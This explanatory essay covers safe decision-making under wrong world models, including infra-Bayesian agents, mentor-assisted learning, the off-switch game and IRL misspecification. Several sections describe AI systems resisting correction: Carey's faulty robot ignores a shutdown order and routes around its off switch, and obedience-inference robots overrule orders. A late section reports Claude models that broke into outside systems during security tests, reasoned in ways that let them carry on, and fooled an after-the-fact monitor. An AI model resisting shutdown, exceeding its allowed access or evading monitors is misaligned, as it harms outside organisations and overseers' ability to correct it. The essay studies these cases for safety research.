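| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 10 | 9.0 |

The detour is better if the river is usually low, but its worst total is 8.8, at h = 0.65. The boat's total is always 10, so the courier sticks to the plan. The courier also sticks to it if the river is high on Monday, because switching to the detour then could lower the total to 6.

To be consistent in this way, the courier has to remember what it would have done, and earned, if Monday had gone differently. Unlike a Bayesian posterior, the updated beliefs therefore depend on the agent's goals as well as the evidence. If the set contains only one model, the offset is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. The rule then reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating, once values are rescaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1.

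### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent based on these ideas, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. Its beliefs can combine two kinds of uncertainty. A *classical mixture* averages hypotheses using probabilities, and a *Knightian mixture* takes the worst case over them. If the closure rate may be 0.1 or 0.3, the bridge is worth 4 under a classical mixture with equal weights and 1 under a Knightian mixture. The agent can also nest one kind of mixture inside the other. A set of models is usually infinite, but the agent stores and updates only its corners, because only they can determine the worst case and updating never creates new ones.

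In a bandit with Knightian uncertainty, this agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents. This advantage depends on the problem, since maximin can also favour the action with the larger worst-case regret, as when the courier chooses the road over the bridge.

The experiments also included Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and those who take both average $11,000. An agent that treats the boxes' contents as fixed still prefers to take both. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, including how the environment responds to each one, and takes only the opaque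 box.

Both tests are small, and the agent's actions have no lasting effect on a state. The tests show that the rules can run on a computer and recover the intended behaviour, but they don't test the agent in anything like a robust MDP.

### The square-free days again

One argument for partial hypotheses is that learners with complete hypotheses can fail. The courier, for example, has low regret on every hypothesis but buys a useless charm for 1 every day as long as the bridge closes on exactly the square-free days.

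Suppose the courier also considers the rule that the bridge is open on every fourth and every ninth day, and may be open or closed on other days. This rule repeats every 36 days, so it is simple to represent, and it is true of the square-free sequence. It covers a third of all days. Taking the bridge on those days and the road on the rest guarantees an average of 6.

A courier with low regret on this hypothesis can't buy charms every day. The bridge is open on about 39% of days in the square-free sequence, so even someone who knew the whole sequence would average only 6.35. Buying charms every day would reduce this to 5.35, well below the guarantee. The courier can avoid this failure by learning only part of the pattern, without knowing what a square-free number is.

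But the protection depends on having a suitable hypothesis. Suppose each of the courier's hypotheses limits the daily closure probability to a range, such as 0.3 to 0.7, and none includes a pattern over time. Under such a hypothesis, even an adversary can't keep the bridge alternating between open and closed for long, because the pattern has at least a 0.3 chance of breaking each day. A courier who buys a charm every day until the alternation breaks spends at most 3.3 on average, so this rule has low regret on every hypothesis in the set. But if the bridge does alternate, a courier following this rule buys charms forever.

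Adding the hypothesis that anything can happen would help a little, because it guarantees the 4 that the road yields. A courier who always takes the road can then no longer afford a daily charm. But a courier who has noticed the alternation and crosses only on open days averages 7, and could spend up to 3 a day on charms without falling below the guarantee.

### The hot stove

This loophole leads to a broader objection. Suppose the courier has touched a hot stove many times and lost 1 from the burn each time. Its best true hypothesis is the one about weekdays, which guarantees 5.07 a day. Then customers begin to leave tips averaging 2 a day, in a pattern that none of the hypotheses describes, so the courier now earns 7.07 on average. If it starts touching the stove every day, its average falls to 6.07, which still exceeds the guarantee. An agent can therefore satisfy a regret bound and still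 respond to good luck in one part of its life by repeating a mistake it has learned about in another.

One reply is that no sensible algorithm would do this. Methods like those of Kosoy and of Kosoy and Pathak pick a hypothesis that fits the data and follow its best policy. They would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. This seems right about these algorithms, provided they choose sensibly when a hypothesis has several policies with the same guaranteed value, since some of those policies may waste any reward above it.

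Low regret does not rule out touching the stove, so a stronger requirement would be better. When actions have only immediate effects, we can require the agent to do nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. Exp3 meets this requirement, which rules out touching the stove every day because never touching it would have earned 1 more each day. When actions have lasting effects, the requirement can be too hard to meet, as the exponential lower bound for robust MDPs shows.

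Another idea is to require a policy that no other policy beats in every environment the hypothesis allows. The problem is that several hypotheses can be true at once. If the courier knows nothing about the tips, never touching the stove is the obvious choice, but a narrower hypothesis might allow only environments in which touching the stove brings in more tips, and the best policy for that hypothesis is to touch it. With a rich enough set of hypotheses, one like this always remains possible, so an agent that keeps learning may have to touch the stove again from time to time. On this view, meeting the objection would require a certainty that no learner can have. It still seems odd that unexplained tips weaken the guarantee about the stove, and a learner that explored it less and less often would be easier to accept than one that started touching it daily.

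The Morse-code promises, in which the bridge's closures keep spelling out new rewards for buying charms, depend on the same gap. The courier loses 10 at each closure, and the charms do nothing. Infra-Bayesianism allows the hypothesis that charms have no effect and the bridge may otherwise behave in any way. This hypothesis is true, but it doesn't protect the courier. Its worst case is a closure every day, so it guarantees only −10 a day. If the bridge closes on half the days, a courier who complies with the messages averages −6 a day and has no regret under this hypothesis.

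A tighter hypothesis would close the gap. If the bridge closes on at most five days in every ten, whatever the courier buys, the guarantee is −5. A courier with low regret on this hypothesis can comply for only a share of their life that shrinks toward zero as that life gets longer. They can still test the early promises, because they lose little by doing so over a long life and would benefit if one were kept. The designer or the learner's prior has to supply a hypothesis that limits closures this tightly. Without one, the regret bound allows the courier to keep buying.

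## What a wrong model does to safety

A courier who wrongly takes the bridge can take the road the next day, but some mistakes can't be undone. A *trap* is an action that permanently rules out good outcomes, such as driving onto a bridge that then collapses. An agent can't learn to avoid a trap by trial and error, because trying it once causes the permanent loss.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In a courier version of the problem, the courier reaches a fork where one road leads to a town in which it earns 10 a day and the other to a town in which it earns nothing. The roads look the same, and the courier can't return from either. However it chooses, there is a version of the world in which it takes the wrong road with probability at least one half, so its expected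 regret is at least 5 a day forever.

Regret guarantees usually leave this problem out. Some require that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone regularly returns it to the start. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. A courier stuck in the poor town has no regret by that standard, since nothing it could do there would pay more.

Low average regret is also too weak a standard when mistakes can be fatal. Suppose a learner makes √T mistakes in T days, and each has a 1% chance of killing the courier. Over 10,000 days, the learner makes 100 mistakes, and the courier has a 37% chance of surviving. Over a million days, it makes 1,000 mistakes. The average risk per day is ten times lower, but the courier's chance of surviving is about 0.004%.

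### Pessimism and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that applies maximin to its most probable models. The agent selects models in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds β.

Maximin alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can hand a decision to a *mentor*, a person or policy that the designers trust. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were right. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

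Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has driven a loaded van over the old bridge, and consider a copy of the true model in which doing so brings zero reward forever. Until someone tries it, the copy and the original predict the same observations, so no data can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Crossing with a loaded van then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

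The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999, while β = 0.95 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of watching the mentor first could raise the relevant probability a good deal.

The main advantage is that the designers don't have to list the dangers in advance, but the agent avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones. Once the mentor has caused an event, the agent also loses this protection against it, even if the mentor was merely lucky. The agent can still do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent ends up taking the better one more than half the time.

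All this assumes realizability, and any set of models large enough to make that assumption plausible is far too large to compute with. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, make the same assumption for another agent with a mentor, and concede that the agent would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

Part of the protection might survive even if the set of models doesn't include the true one. A doomsday copy of any model, true or not, fits the data as well as the original until the event happens. But the proof would no longer establish that some model and its copy always keep enough probability. The guarantee of doing as well as the mentor would also no longer hold.

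### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has no world model. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its score is their product over all rounds.

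The agent relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking that action in another is less safe than what the mentor would do there by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't infer which one from the other sections.

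With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent has no advice for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of them. On average, a wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't fatal. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks before taking an action if it hasn't seen the mentor take that action in a situation close enough to the current one. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of rounds grows, the total extra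 risk compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the share of rounds on which the agent asks.

How quickly this happens depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that needs one number per situation must ask about 100,000 questions, and the added risk is about 1%. With ten numbers, it must ask about 720,000 questions and the added risk is about 52%, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

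The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can, under similar assumptions. They split the agent's regret into the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches and the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have. They prove that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both losses small, because an agent that nearly always acts as safely as the mentor also ends up in similar states. An earlier guarantee by Kosoy covers finitely many states and hypotheses. It requires only that the mentor avoid unsafe actions and sometimes take the best one, and the agent can then become better than the mentor.

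These results replace the assumption of a true world model with assumptions about similarity and the mentor. The agent must measure distances perfectly, which in practice means recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem. Similar situations can also need different actions. If a bridge holds 3 tonnes, a 2.9-tonne van and a 3.1-tonne van are in similar situations, but advice to cross that is safe for the lighter van would destroy the heavier one. The bounds allow for this only through a large L, and no finite L exists for a perfectly sharp limit.

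### When a robot has a reason to defer

An agent may also have a wrong model of the people it works for. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan whose value to the person is U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

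Suppose a delivery robot could take a shortcut across its owner's garden, which is worth 10 if the owner doesn't mind and −20 if the owner does. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner doesn't mind, so acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for the owner to decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the owner stops the plan whenever it is bad. The robot gains 6 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan's value could be either positive or negative.

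If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot still defers as long as e is below 46%. But for a robot that is 99% sure the owner doesn't mind, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only if e is below about 2%. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

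Misplaced confidence can do harm. Suppose the robot is 99% sure the owner won't object to the short cut, but owners in fact object 30% of the time. If the owner errs 5% of the time, the robot goes ahead without asking and averages 1, when waiting would have averaged 6.35. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot has less reason to allow a shutdown when it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

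### Missing preferences and a wrong sign

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines where such confidence might come from. Their robot infers a person's preferences from a series of orders. It describes each action by several features and assumes that the person values a weighted sum of them. If the features are right and the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the weights does better than one that obeys every order.

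The robot can follow an order only if some set of weights on the features it knows about makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose it knows that its owner wants a fast, cheap route, but not that the owner also cares about noise. If the owner orders a slow, expensive, quiet route, no weights on speed and cost make that route the best one, so the robot overrules the order. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. For safety, a designer should therefore err towards including too many features.

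Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders and checks how many it would have followed based on its own estimate of the weights. If it would have disobeyed many, its features are probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. The test requires a robot that picks the weights under which the orders are most likely, because such a robot should follow almost any first order that its features can explain. In the simulations, a robot using this test did better than the ordinary robot when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

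A feature test wouldn't catch every mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot that may have an error in its reward function. Plan A is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and only the person knows which. Plan B is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values plan A at 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is uncertain, as it should be according to the off-switch game, but this doesn't help because it rates plan A above plan B under both possibilities. Nothing the person does can change its choice. If the person orders it to shut down after it has started plan A, it continues, because it values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. The person loses 50 this way in 5% of cases, and the expected result is negative whatever they do.

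Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code obedience to the off switch, the person can order plan B and press the switch if the robot starts plan A. This averages 0.9, but a faulty robot that finds a way around the switch will use it.
- If the robot receives a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot shuts itself down and does nothing useful.
- If shutting down pays exactly what the robot expects from continuing, it accepts the switch when avoiding it costs a little, and avoids it when doing so pays a little.

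Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified module. The later *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that Hadfield-Menell and the other originators of the CIRL approach never believed it would work under Carey's assumptions. The two sides don't seem to disagree about the mathematics. But an off switch is mainly needed when something else has gone wrong, so Carey's assumptions are more relevant for judging it.

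### Inferring what people want from what they do

To infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, a robot needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. The usual models treat people as either optimal or noisily optimal, which means they choose better actions more often. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), these models are well known to be wrong in most applications.

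Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much an error in the behaviour model affects the inferred reward function. Their main measure of error in the inferred rewards is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies the same way. They don't use the plain difference between the two sets of rewards because doubling every reward makes that difference large without changing which policies are better. They conclude that a very mild error in the behaviour model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards.

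For example, suppose an owner prefers the road and, according to the robot's behaviour model, would take it on 51% of days. On two of every hundred days, the model predicts the road but the owner takes the bridge out of habit. The robot therefore sees the owner take the road on only 49% of days and wrongly infers a preference for the bridge. This mistake hardly matters if the owner is almost indifferent. But a distracted owner with strong preferences might also choose almost evenly, and then the mistake is harmful.

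A wrong discount factor can also distort what the robot infers about its owner's values. In the earlier choice of contracts, an owner with γ = 0.98 prefers a contract that pays 0.3 a day to one that pays nothing for 100 days and 1 a day afterwards. If the robot assumes γ = 0.99, it can explain this choice only by supposing that the owner values the later income at less than 0.82 a day.

Some errors are harmless. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that chooses the weights that make the person's orders most likely acts the same way even if it misjudges how noisy the person's choices are. The mistake scales all the weights equally, so their ranking of actions doesn't change. The Bayesian robot that would be optimal under a correct model lacks this protection, because the assumed noise changes how strongly its prior affects the estimate.

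Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a robot can't learn the behaviour model and the preferences together from a single set of data if it just looks for the simplest joint explanation. For example, an owner who always takes the bridge may like it and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a correct model of the owner's behaviour may leave the goal uncertain. Suppose an owner in a hurry always takes the bridge, while one who isn't picks the bridge or the road at random. If both kinds of owner are equally common, seeing one trip over the bridge raises the probability that the owner is in a hurry to only 2/3, however rational the owner is. A robot that ignores this limit will be too confident about the goal, and so too slow to defer.

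### Safety proofs about a model

Some researchers want AI systems to come with a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

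Such a proof holds only for the model. If the model leaves out a rule, a valid proof may be irrelevant to the real environment, as it would be for the simulated cart whose program lacked a wall. If the model's error has a known limit, part of the guarantee carries over. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm over 1,000 steps is at most 0.1% in the model, and the model misplaces at most 0.01% of the probability at each step. By the overlap argument of Lobel and Parr, the errors can add up to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so the real probability of harm could be as high as 9.6%. To keep the added risk to 0.1%, the error per step would have to be about a hundred times smaller.

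Where the designers are unsure of the right probabilities, a world model can use a credal set (a set of probability distributions) instead of a single distribution. This protects against errors as long as the correct distribution is in the set. Monitoring the model's predictions during use also helps, provided the first wrong prediction comes before the harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guard that assigns probabilities to many theories of the world instead of relying on a single model. Before each action, the guard looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm, and it blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. The aim is to limit the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is true.

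Such a limit can be based on a fact from Cohen and Hutter's proof. If the true theory has prior probability w, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls to δw or below is at most δ. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of always staying above 0.0005. The guard can therefore use the highest probability of harm given by any theory whose posterior is above 0.0005, and with 95% confidence the true probability of harm never exceeds that value.

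This can make the guard very cautious. If a theory with posterior probability 0.0006 gives the bridge a 50% chance of collapse, the guard must use 50%, even if the bridge is safe under every other theory. As more data comes in, false theories drop below the cutoff and the limit becomes tighter.

If none of the theories considered is true, the limit can fail even as the guard's confidence grows. For example, the courier considered only closure rates of 0.1 and 0.9 when the true rate was 0.45. With equal priors and δ = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.025, and after 50 typical days the posterior probability of the 0.9 rate is far below it. The guard's upper limit on the probability that the bridge is closed is then 0.1, less than a quarter of the true figure.

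Both proposals remain research programmes in 2026. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work related to the first through its Safeguarded AI programme, and Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop safer systems along the lines of the second. The theorems show what would follow from a good enough world model or set of theories, but nobody yet knows how to obtain one for an AI system that acts in the open world, or how to show that it is good enough. Recovering a model from an agent's choices could reveal what the agent expects, but someone would still have to check those expectations against the world.

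### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

In 2026 several AI models acted on a false account of their surroundings and harmed real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth case. In all four cases, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard for such tests.

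Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as part of the simulation. In its September assessment, it withdrew that account and said it should not have inferred what the models believed from their statements alone. It now finds two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, in which they were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

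The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic edited what the model had seen and reran it from points in the original record. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Other copies of the model, which saw the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge that the system was real.

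The other cases differ. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. In most reruns, however, it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, though Anthropic has not yet studied that case as closely.

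Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and no single root cause. It warns that its replications of the Mythos 5 incident are themselves simulations, so their results may not carry over to real settings, and that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to why it acts. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently.

One interpretation is that the developers gave the models a wrong description of the environment and the models failed to correct it. This fits the research model best, at least in the original run, but it doesn't fully explain Mythos 5, whose actions barely changed as the evidence against the description grew.

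A wrong belief would not have justified the actions anyway. Suppose completing the exercise has a value of 10 and attacking a real system has a value of −1,000. An agent should then proceed only if it puts the probability that the system is real below about 1%. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should stop or ask. The methods of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues aim to ensure this. But asking requires someone to answer, and the early Opus 4.6 model apparently had no way to end its task.

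Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught them, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led that monitor, too, to classify the surroundings as simulated.
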